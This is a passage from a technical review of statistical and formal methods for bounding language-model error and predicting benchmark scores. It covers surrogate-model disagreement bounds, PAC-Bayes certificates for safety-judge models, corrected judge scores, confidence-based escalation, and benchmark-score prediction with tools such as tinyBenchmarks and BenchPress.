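The region is also hard to choose. A small change to every pixel of a photograph gives another photograph. For a text, the corresponding region is a box around its tokens' vectors. Almost no point in that box corresponds to any text, and a paraphrase can lie far outside it. The developer could instead list permitted texts, but allowing five synonyms in each of ten places gives about 10 million texts that are all variations on one sentence.

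The surrogate also has to resemble the full model neuron by neuron. Quantization and pruning keep the neurons paired, although Teuber and colleagues warn that larger changes to the weights can reduce the benefit of tracking differences between the two networks. A separately trained smaller model has no such pairing, so the developer would have to bound the two networks separately or merge them into one. The merged networks that Paulsen and colleagues tried produced extremely wide ranges.

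Existing methods can check large models when two programs are supposed to compute exactly the same function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of one model in different software frameworks, and an earlier project, TrainVerify, checks that engineers have correctly divided the training of a language model among many processors. Such methods can use algebraic rules to rewrite one calculation as the other. This finds programming errors, but it doesn't work for a surrogate with altered weights, because no algebraic rule turns a weight of 1 into 0.9.

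### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

All these programs work from the weights and use no knowledge of what the network has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to run them all, and on average the models were right on 99.92 per cent of them.

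Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on this accuracy, which is exactly the share of inputs on which the transformer agrees with a one-line program that returns the largest number. That program is a much simpler surrogate for the transformer, so the results are also lower bounds on how often a surrogate agrees with the model it replaces.

The transformers turned out to work in a simple way. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the layer then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right on 10, 25, 63, 40, it is enough to check simpler lists with the same maximum and the same last number, in which the remaining places hold copies of numbers from the original list, such as 10,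 10, 63, 40 and 25, 25, 63, 40. If the model is right on all of these, no mixture can make it wrong. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, most of them shorter still:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
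| Check the simpler lists ("cubic") | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Treat groups of lists together ("sub-cubic") | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| One part replaced by a simple approximation, with a crude limit on the rest | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. Shortening the proof further weakens the bound substantially at each step. The correction in the third row addresses the same problem as in the two-neuron example, where two parts of a calculation depend on the same number but a careless bound takes the worst case for each part separately.

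Proofs also gave tighter bounds when the explanation was more faithful. One matrix controls how much attention each number receives. Its main component, which measures the size of the number, is about 620 times as large as the next. In models where this component was more dominant, proofs that ignored the other components gave tighter bounds for the same amount of work.

The errors left over after the explanation cause the most trouble. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices. If a proof multiplies them out and then keeps only the main component, the leftover error is small. Simplifying each matrix first makes the proof shorter, but the proof must then allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks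 there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, so the difficulty may persist even if researchers understand the main mechanism well.

Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models with lists of other lengths, but all were transformers with one attention layer and without the feed-forward or normalization layers of a real language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. It credits Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) with developing the method alongside Gross. For the leftover errors, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might work for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof.

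## Statistical bounds on the gap between surrogate and full model

A developer can estimate how often a surrogate disagrees with the full model by running both on a few thousand random inputs, though nobody can yet prove that two large language models agree on every text in a useful set. By the rule of three, if the models agree on all of 3,000 inputs, the disagreement rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the developer also has a bound on the surrogate's error rate, the same runs bound how often the full model is wrong. A few hundred expert judgments can also correct an automated judge's scores, or show when its verdicts are reliable enough to use.

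### From disagreement to error

Let $y$ be the correct answer to an input $x$. If the full model $f$ is wrong on $x$, then either the surrogate $g$ is wrong too, or $g$ is right and the two models disagree. Therefore

$$\Pr[f \neq y] \le \Pr[g \neq y] + \Pr[f \neq g].$$

Only the first term on the right involves correct answers. The second compares the models with each other, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs.

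Suppose an earlier certificate limits the surrogate's error rate to 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The developer runs both models on 5,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, and they disagree on 50. The observed disagreement rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be higher. Its upper limit is 1.26 per cent, the rate at which 50 or fewer disagreements would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The full model's error rate is therefore at most the sum of the two limits, about 9.3 per cent.

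Each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that both hold may be as low as 90 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the developer can require 97.5 per cent confidence in each limit. This raises the limit on disagreement only slightly, to 1.32 per cent, but the surrogate's certificate would also have to hold at 97.5 per cent confidence.

Most of the benefit comes from the first 1,000 runs. With 10 disagreements in 1,000 inputs, the bound is 1.7 per cent, and the other 4,000 runs lower it by less than half a percentage point.

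This method can't show that the full model is better than its surrogate. The full model may have been right in all 50 disagreements, but without labels the developer has to allow for it being wrong in all of them. The bound on the full model's error is therefore always higher than the bound on the surrogate's, even though people usually build the larger model because it is more accurate.

Swapping $f$ and $g$ gives the reverse inequality, so the two error rates differ by at most the disagreement rate. This form is more useful for a compressed copy because it requires no certificate for either model. The bound can be loose because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel, as they did in the comparisons Singh collected.

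### Three ways to certify the surrogate

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) applies this inequality to networks too complex for most older error bounds. The full models include a small network for handwritten digits, the larger ResNet18 for CIFAR10 photographs, and two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogate has to be simple enough to certify but still agree with the full model on most inputs.

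Sample compression can produce such a surrogate by training it on a small part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest. If the developer chooses the training part at random, the rest is an ordinary test set. If an algorithm picks the most helpful examples, the bound must include a penalty for the number of selections the algorithm could have made.

Model compression instead limits the number of bits needed to describe the surrogate. Suppose $L$ bits are enough to describe any surrogate that training might produce, so there are at most $2^L$ candidates. For one candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its true error exceeds its error on $n$ random examples by more than $\varepsilon$. That chance is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to any candidate is at most $2^L$ times as large. Setting the product equal to a permitted failure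 probability $\delta$ gives

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This holds for all candidates at once, including the one training selects, so the developer can use the same examples for training and the certificate. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates that could fit the examples by luck.

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalizes this argument. Before seeing the examples, the developer assigns a prior probability to every candidate. Training then produces a new distribution over candidates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much this distribution differs from the prior, replaces $L\ln 2$ in the penalty. It equals $L\ln 2$ when the new distribution puts all its probability on a single network with prior probability $2^{-L}$. In their PAC-Bayes experiments, Bazinet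 and colleagues use surrogates with random noise in the weights, which keeps the divergence small.

They report these upper limits on the full models' error rates, with 99 per cent confidence:

| Method | Digits | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate trained on examples picked by an algorithm (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
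| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Earlier bound based on dividing up the input space | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Earlier bound based on the size of the weights | above 100% | above 100% |
| Full model's error on test data | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The earlier bounds give almost no information, because random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The bound based on the weights is more than a million times 100 per cent, even for classifying digits.

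The new bounds are much better but still several times the measured error. On CIFAR10, the model-compression surrogate had an error bound of 20.2 per cent. Disagreement with ResNet18 added another 14.9 points, so a surrogate simple enough to certify was quite a poor imitation of the full model.

If the developer has labels for the comparison inputs, testing the full model on them directly gives a tighter bound. The digit experiment used 10,800 images to measure disagreement. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the full model would get about 54 wrong, which would bound its true error rate at about 0.7 per cent, compared with a bound of 1.8 per cent using the best surrogate. The indirect method is useful when labels are scarce but unlabelled inputs are plentiful. The full model can then train on every labelled example, because the disagreement test needs only unlabelled ones.

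### GPT-2 and quantized copies

For the language models, Bazinet and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate the full model's answers. Each surrogate added about 2 kilobytes of learned adjustments to an otherwise fixed network. They measured error with the Huber loss, which here depends on the predicted probabilities and is always below 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 but a bound of 0.152, which is about 15 times as large and close to the maximum. The bounds on the ordinary error rate were below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, for both models.

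These bounds are loose partly because they count the penalty for the surrogate's description twice. The surrogate was trained on the same unlabelled reviews used to measure its disagreement with the full model, so both terms of each bound must allow for the number of candidate surrogates. The experiment also required the full model to classify about 2.8 million reviews, far more than a few thousand runs.

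A quantized copy is easier to compare with its original. For the best 4-bit copies of DistilBERT and GPT-2, the upper bound on how often copy and original disagree was about 2 per cent. Their error rates on new reviews from the same source are therefore within about two percentage points of the originals'. The bound was lowest with 8-bit weights, while 2-bit copies performed much worse than the originals.

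All these tasks have a fixed list of possible answers. Bazinet and colleagues suggest extending the method to generated text by bounding the error token by token, but they haven't done so.

### Certificates for language-model judges

Developers increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to assess the output of another. The judge is a surrogate for human reviewers, whose labels take the place of the full model's answers. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges that decide whether a response is safe.

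The judges start as existing safety models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Training leaves the models' weights unchanged and adds an adaptor, a small set of numbers that modifies their effect. The original weights don't count towards the description length because they were fixed before anyone drew the labelled sample. An 8-billion-parameter judge can therefore have a shorter description length than a tiny network trained from scratch.

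The most compact adaptor in the study, LoRA-GT, can have as few as one trainable number per layer. In a model with 32 layers, storing each number in 2 bits takes 64 bits. A single 16-bit scale, used to convert the stored values back into real numbers, brings the total to 80 bits. An earlier version kept a separate scale for every layer, which would raise the total to 576 bits.

With 80 bits and 792 labelled examples, the penalty in the formula above is about 19 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. An ordinary adaptor, known as LoRA, needs at least 800,000 bits. Even with 300,000 examples, its penalty is about 96 points, which leaves no useful certificate once the training error is added. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but the result is similar. Their figures for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model are:

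| Dataset | Labelled examples | LoRA: test error | LoRA: certified limit | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 100% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 100% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 100% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 100% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and error measure. Tightness depended much less on the size of the underlying model than on the length of the adaptor's description. But in every row of the table, the ordinary adaptor made fewer mistakes on test data than LoRA-GT, although its certificate was useless. On Egida, choosing the certifiable judge raised the test error by about six points.

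Shortening the description also helps only up to a point. Storing each number in 2 bits gave the best certificates on average for the two small datasets, but 4 bits worked better for the two large ones, because the penalty per bit was already small and coarser rounding caused more mistakes.

The main advantage of a PAC-Bayes certificate over an ordinary held-out test is that the judge can train on all the labelled data. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds from held-out examples. The held-out test gave better bounds once about 10 per cent of the data was set aside on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods were always within three percentage points of each other. The certificate is therefore most useful to someone who has a few hundred labels and can't set any aside for testing.

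It also depends on the original safety model not having been trained on the certification examples. If it had been, its weights would contain information about those examples that the description length doesn't include. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap, but the datasets are public.

### Correcting a judge's average score

Developers often want an estimate of a model's score, such as the share of its answers that experts would accept, rather than just an upper limit on error. A judge can easily mark thousands of answers, but its average mark can be biased, and marking more answers will not reduce that bias.

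Errors like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the judge's answers serve as the key. A newer model that is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, loses a point for each of those questions, so the best such model gets the lowest score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this and show that high agreement with experts doesn't rule out large errors in the score. A judge that agrees with experts on 85 per cent of answers can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart.

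A small number of expert scores can remove this error on average. Let $s$ be the expert's score for an answer and $\tilde s$ the judge's. The developer averages the judge's scores over $N$ answers and corrects the result with $n$ other answers that both have scored:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\tilde s_j - s_j).$$

The second average estimates the judge's mean error. If both sets are random samples from the same distribution, the corrected score is right on average, however poor the judge is.

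Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of 100,000 answers. On another 500, the judge accepts 405 and the experts accept 380. The judge's mean error on those 500 is 25/500, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected score is 80 − 5 = 75 per cent.

Suppose also that, among those 500 answers, the judge accepts 35 that the experts reject and rejects 10 that they accept. The corrected score then has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 using the experts' scores alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about twice as many expert scores.

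### Correlation and the factor of two

The correction can make the estimate less precise if the judge is poor. Giving the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$ solves this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s_n + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde s}_N - \bar{\tilde s}_n),$$

where each bar is an average over the number of answers in its subscript. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the estimator above. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the judge. When $N$ is very large, the variance is that of $s - \lambda\tilde s$ divided by $n$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ is the same as fitting a straight line that predicts $s$ from $\tilde s$, which leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $s$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. The judge therefore increases the effective number of expert scores by at most a factor of

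$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3. In the example, the judge agrees with the experts on 91 per cent of answers, but the correlation is only 0.74, so the factor is 2.2. More judge scores can't raise the factor above this maximum, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when every score is either pass or fail, no other unbiased method using the same kind of data does better.

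They also prove that the factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of questions. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time but give no information. The best judge with 90 per cent agreement rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Its squared correlation with the experts' scores is 0.44, so the factor is 1.8. As the model's success rate approaches 100 per cent, the factor for the best such judge approaches 2.

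This limit applies when developers most need help, which is when a new model may be better than any available judge. The limit is weaker if checking an answer is easier than producing one. For instance, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to a factor of 4. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a verdict helps in practice, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit for that case.

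Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference, but the idea is older. In 1952, as *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) recounts, Horvitz and Thompson proposed weighting each survey response by the inverse of its chance of selection. The augmented version, which *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) traces to Robins and colleagues in 1994, adds predictions for every case:

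$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\tilde s_i + \frac{W_i}{\pi_i}(s_i - \tilde s_i)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the total number of answers, $W_i$ is 1 if an expert scored answer $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the developer selected it for expert scoring. If every answer has the same chance, this is essentially the corrected estimator. Unequal chances let the developer send more of the difficult answers to experts without biasing the result. But an easy answer with a 1 per cent chance of selection gets a weight of 100, so one unexpected mistake by the judge can change the estimate substantially.

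The prediction $\tilde s$ can come from older models' results instead of a judge. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use those results to predict a new model's result on each question, then correct the predictions using a few questions that the new model has answered. The gains are generally modest.

Some methods try to correct a judge using assumptions about its errors. Judges often prefer longer answers, for example, so a developer might adjust every score for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this can make the result worse when longer answers are also better according to the reference ranking. On Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each prompt, the method found 58 per cent of the two best answers without the adjustment and 52 per cent with it.

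*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of a model's answers. If it accepts between 95 and 100 per cent of good answers and between 20 and 40 per cent of bad ones, the true share of good answers is between 67 and 80 per cent. This range is only as reliable as the assumed limits, which have to hold for the model under test.

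### Escalating when the judge is unsure

An accurate average still doesn't show which individual verdicts to trust. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), judge models predict which of two responses most human annotators would prefer. The system accepts a small judge's verdict only when that judge's confidence is above a threshold. It passes the other cases to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and gives no verdict if no judge is confident enough.

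To set a threshold, the developer first collects human preferences for a few hundred random pairs of responses. The software starts with a strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs the judge would decide, and computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops when this limit first exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that met it.

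Suppose the target is at most 10 per cent disagreement, with 90 per cent confidence. If the judge decides 100 calibration pairs at some threshold, five disagreements give an upper limit of 9.1 per cent, so the threshold passes. Six give a limit slightly above 10 per cent, so it fails. A threshold with fewer than 22 decided pairs can't pass, even with no disagreements.

Testing many thresholds on the same data would normally require a stricter limit for each one, but testing them in a fixed order avoids this. A threshold is bad if its true disagreement rate is above the target. The software can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 10 per cent chance of happening.

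The guarantee doesn't require the confidence score to be accurate, but a better score lets the judge decide more cases. Jung and colleagues found that judges were usually overconfident. They got a better score by showing the judge examples of one annotator's preferences at a time and checking how consistent its answers were across annotators. With GPT-4 on one dataset, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 22 to 10 percentage points.

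They then tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90 per cent agreement and 500 calibration pairs. The table shows averages over 1,000 random divisions of the data:

| Method | Pairs decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its stated confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on observed disagreement without a margin for chance | 57.7% | 47.5% |
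| Three judges with calibrated thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The calibrated method met its target about as often as guaranteed, and it decided only slightly fewer pairs than the version without a margin. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, handled more than half of the decided pairs. On real conversations with chatbots, where the target was 80 per cent agreement, the system decided 79 per cent of pairs and used GPT-4 for only about an eighth of those.

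The same procedure could determine when a small model may answer in place of a large one. The large model's answers would replace the human preferences during calibration, and the large model would answer every input on which the small model's confidence was too low. If the small model answered 56 per cent of inputs and disagreed with the large model on at most 10 per cent of those, the overall disagreement rate would be at most 5.6 per cent. *One Model, Two Precisions* measures the disagreement between quantized copies, which could serve as the confidence score.

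Unlike the reduced basis bound, the threshold's guarantee holds only on average over the answers that pass it. The judge could be wrong on nearly every pair of a rare type and still meet the target.

Dorner and colleagues point out that skipping uncertain cases instead of passing them on creates another problem. If a judge gives no verdict on hard questions, and one model is better mainly on those, comparing the models on the remaining questions understates the difference.

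### When the distribution changes

Like the rule of three, all these guarantees lapse when the distribution changes, though a bounded change can leave a weaker limit. Each guarantee then needs different data to restore it:

| Guarantee | What the developer needs for the new distribution |
|---|---|
| Limit on the disagreement between two models | Both models' answers to a new random sample, without labels |
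| Limit on the full model's error from a certified surrogate | The same, plus labelled inputs to certify the surrogate again |
| PAC-Bayes certificate for a judge | A new labelled sample |
| Corrected average score | Expert scores for a new random sample |
| Escalation threshold | Human preferences, or the large model's answers, for new calibration inputs |

For a judge, the distribution includes the behaviour of the model it monitors. Lamb and colleagues note that the certificate no longer applies if that model, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or the mix of users' prompts changes. Attempts to trick the monitored model don't invalidate the certificate if the sample included them in the same proportion, but a new kind of attack does.

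A corrected score has a similar restriction, because the judge's mean error can differ greatly from one model to another. A correction measured on last year's model may be wrong for its successor even if the questions are the same, so the developer needs new expert scores for each model.

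## Predicting benchmark scores from a few tests

Testing a large model takes a lot of computation. Running one model through HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, can take more than 4,000 hours of processor time, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Developers therefore run part of a test, or a few tests out of many, and use the scores of earlier models to predict the remaining results. This resembles the reduced basis method, which builds each new answer by combining patterns from a few full runs.

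### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

Maia Polo and colleagues shortened MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. They chose the questions using question-by-question results from three quarters of a set of 395 models, and kept the rest for testing. They predicted each test model's score on the full exam from its 100 answers, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. Only one model, an extremely weak one, had an error above 4 points. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 4 points, and halving that error would take nearly 400 random questions.

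Their method relies on item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams such as the GRE. The theory gives each test-taker $l$ a list of abilities $\theta_l$. Each question $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$ and a list $a_i$ that describes how much it depends on each ability. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i \cdot \theta_l - b_i)}}.$$

If ability is a single number, a model with $\theta = 1$ has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If the difficulty rises to $b = 3$, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

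Fitting this formula to the old models' results gives values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ for every question. The software sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar values and picks the most typical question from each group. The new model answers these 100 questions, and the software estimates its abilities from the answers. The formula then gives the probability that the model would answer each of the other 13,900 questions correctly. The final estimate combines this prediction with the model's actual score on the 100 questions, where each question is weighted by the size of its group. The actual score gets more weight as the number of questions grows, because extra questions reduce its sampling error but do not correct errors in the formula.

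The errors were about as small when the test models were the newest quarter of the collection. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that answer complicated questions but fail simple ones, and after capabilities increase rapidly. They recommend periodically updating the chosen questions using results from newer models.

### Models stronger than any before

A newer model on a public leaderboard is not necessarily stronger than the older ones. Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately scores can be predicted when every new model is stronger. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results for at least 84 models on each, and let each method use 50 questions per new model. In the easier test, the new models were a random quarter of the collection. In the harder one, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30 per cent.

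The simplest method reports the average on a random sample of questions. Another takes the same random sample and uses the old models' results to fit a regression, which predicts the full score from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points for these two and three others, including a version with 200 questions:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
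|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| The method of *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When new models resembled old ones, regression with 50 questions cut the error by an average of 37 per cent across the benchmarks. Choosing the questions by trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the one that worked best on the old models increased that reduction only to 42 per cent.

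With stronger models, the same regression had three times the error of plain sampling. If the old models average 50 per cent and one of them gets 70 per cent of a small sample right, part of that score is probably luck, so the fitted formula might predict 62. That correction makes sense for a model like the old ones, but the same formula turns a sample score of 90 into 74, which is far too low for a new model whose true score is 90. Asking more questions removes the luck but leaves most of this error, as the last column shows.

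The corrected estimator, which uses the random sample to correct the average of the predictions, was the only method that beat plain sampling on average in the harder test. It beat plain sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the saving fell from 30 per cent with similar models to 13 per cent with stronger ones. With 200 questions and stronger models, the saving was 2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to similarity between models. They measure how much more often two models are right or wrong on the same questions than chance would produce. Two models that each get 80 per cent right would match on 68 per cent of questions by chance, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they match on 84 per cent, which is halfway between 68 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except plain sampling, the error was larger for models that were less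 similar to the old ones. The same was true of the corrected estimator, which has no systematic error in large samples but loses its extra precision when the old models predict the new one poorly. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, it beat plain sampling on average even with half as many questions, but not for the least similar models.

Plain sampling with more questions is therefore a serious alternative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it beats every other method when it has twice as many questions, even if new models resemble old ones. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions give an error of 3.1 points. They don't support it for similar models, where the error is 3.3 points, slightly worse than regression with 50 questions.

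### From questions to whole benchmarks

A developer can also skip entire benchmarks and predict their scores from the rest. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats skipping benchmarks and shortening a single test as the same problem of predicting scores from an incomplete collection of past responses.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores fill 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells (23.3 per cent). They argue that two numbers per model, or factors, account for most of the differences among models. When they hid some scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained between 91 and 98 per cent of the variation among models.

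Those complete blocks are small. The one with the most benchmarks covers 13 of them but only six models. Once each benchmark's average score is subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the best two factors would explain at least 40 per cent of the variation even if the scores were random. The result from hidden scores is better evidence that two factors are useful, but it does not show that there are only two, because with three quarters of the cells empty there may be too little data to estimate a third accurately.

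The first factor is close to general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates benchmarks for long documents and coding from those for web search and competition mathematics. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that two factors explain 90 per cent of the variation across MMLU's 57 subjects, but that 56 tests of text-embedding models need six factors and a set of 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards needs eight.

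Zeng and Papailiopoulos's program, BenchPress, first stretches percentage scores with the function $\log(s/(100-s))$, so that a rise from 90 to 95 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 60. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \text{overall average} + \text{model offset} + \text{benchmark offset} + u_m \cdot v_b.$$

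The offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The vectors $u_m$ and $v_b$ have two entries each, and the program adjusts them until the formula fits the known scores well. The program then converts the prediction back to the original scale.

On hidden scores, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average. No method could remove all of this error, because repeated runs of one test can differ by 1 to 3 points and different testing software can change a score by more than 5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos obtained a median error of 4.4 points on an enlarged table from August 2026. On a separate table of HELM results, the error was 2.9 points, but guessing each benchmark's median was off by only 4.1.

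### Five probe benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose which benchmarks a developer should run by adding one at a time, always picking the one that most reduced the error over the whole table. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). When only a model's scores on these five were visible, the median error was 3.93 points. When the five benchmarks came from a list of inexpensive ones, the median error was 4.55 points.

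Both numbers are somewhat optimistic. The program chose the probes using the same scores it then predicted. Also, the probe scores, which make up as much as 16 per cent of all the scores in the calculation, count as predictions with zero error.

A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores of the new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The known scores count as perfect predictions here too. The typical model had 34 scores, so with ten known, nearly 30 per cent of the errors are zero by construction. The median of 2.57 is therefore roughly the 29th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. The distortion is much smaller with five known scores.

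When two models had different true scores on a benchmark, BenchPress put them in the right order 84 per cent of the time. This rose to 92 per cent when the scores differed by at least 5 points. BenchPress was less reliable at finding the best models, and typically identified 72 per cent of the models in a benchmark's top tenth.

Smola tested methods for choosing probes on models that were not used to make the choice. On an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, none did significantly better than a random choice. One method chose the five benchmarks that should best predict the others according to the estimated correlations. Its predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average, although the five would have explained 76 per cent of the variation in the other scores if those correlations had been exact. On MMLU, where thousands of models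 have answered every subject, the expected and actual shares of variation explained were almost identical, at 92 per cent.

These results don't contradict the 4.83 points for later models, because Smola used a smaller table and a simpler prediction formula, and the known scores for the 27 models were picked at random instead of coming from the five chosen probes. However, the results make the choice of those five probes less certain. Smola also proves that one selection method always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible value of its objective. But the program calculates that objective from estimated correlations, so the theorem doesn't bound the error in any predicted score.

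### Trust probabilities and intervals

BenchPress gives each prediction a trust probability and an interval. A small neural network first estimates the size of the error from how much other prediction methods disagree about the score and how much relevant data the table holds. Measures of relevant data include the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark, and whether either has a close match elsewhere in the table. BenchPress then calculates the trust probability by taking hidden scores with a similar estimated error and counting how often the prediction was within a chosen distance of the actual score, such as 5 points.

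The error estimate is useful for sorting predictions. Among the 20 per cent of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 overall. A developer could accept these predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

The interval comes from the conformal method with a variable margin, which is wider where the estimated error is larger. The 90 per cent intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60 has a range of about 46 to 74. For a benchmark whose answers are marked right or wrong, testing the model on about 40 random questions would give an equally narrow interval. BenchPress saves more when each question is a long task that takes hours to run.

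As with other conformal intervals, the 90 per cent coverage is an average over scores like those used for calibration. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated on published scores that they had temporarily hidden. Developers want to predict unpublished scores, which may differ from published ones because popular models and benchmarks have many more published scores and companies choose which results to announce. Coverage could therefore be lower for unpublished scores.

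### Where the predictions break

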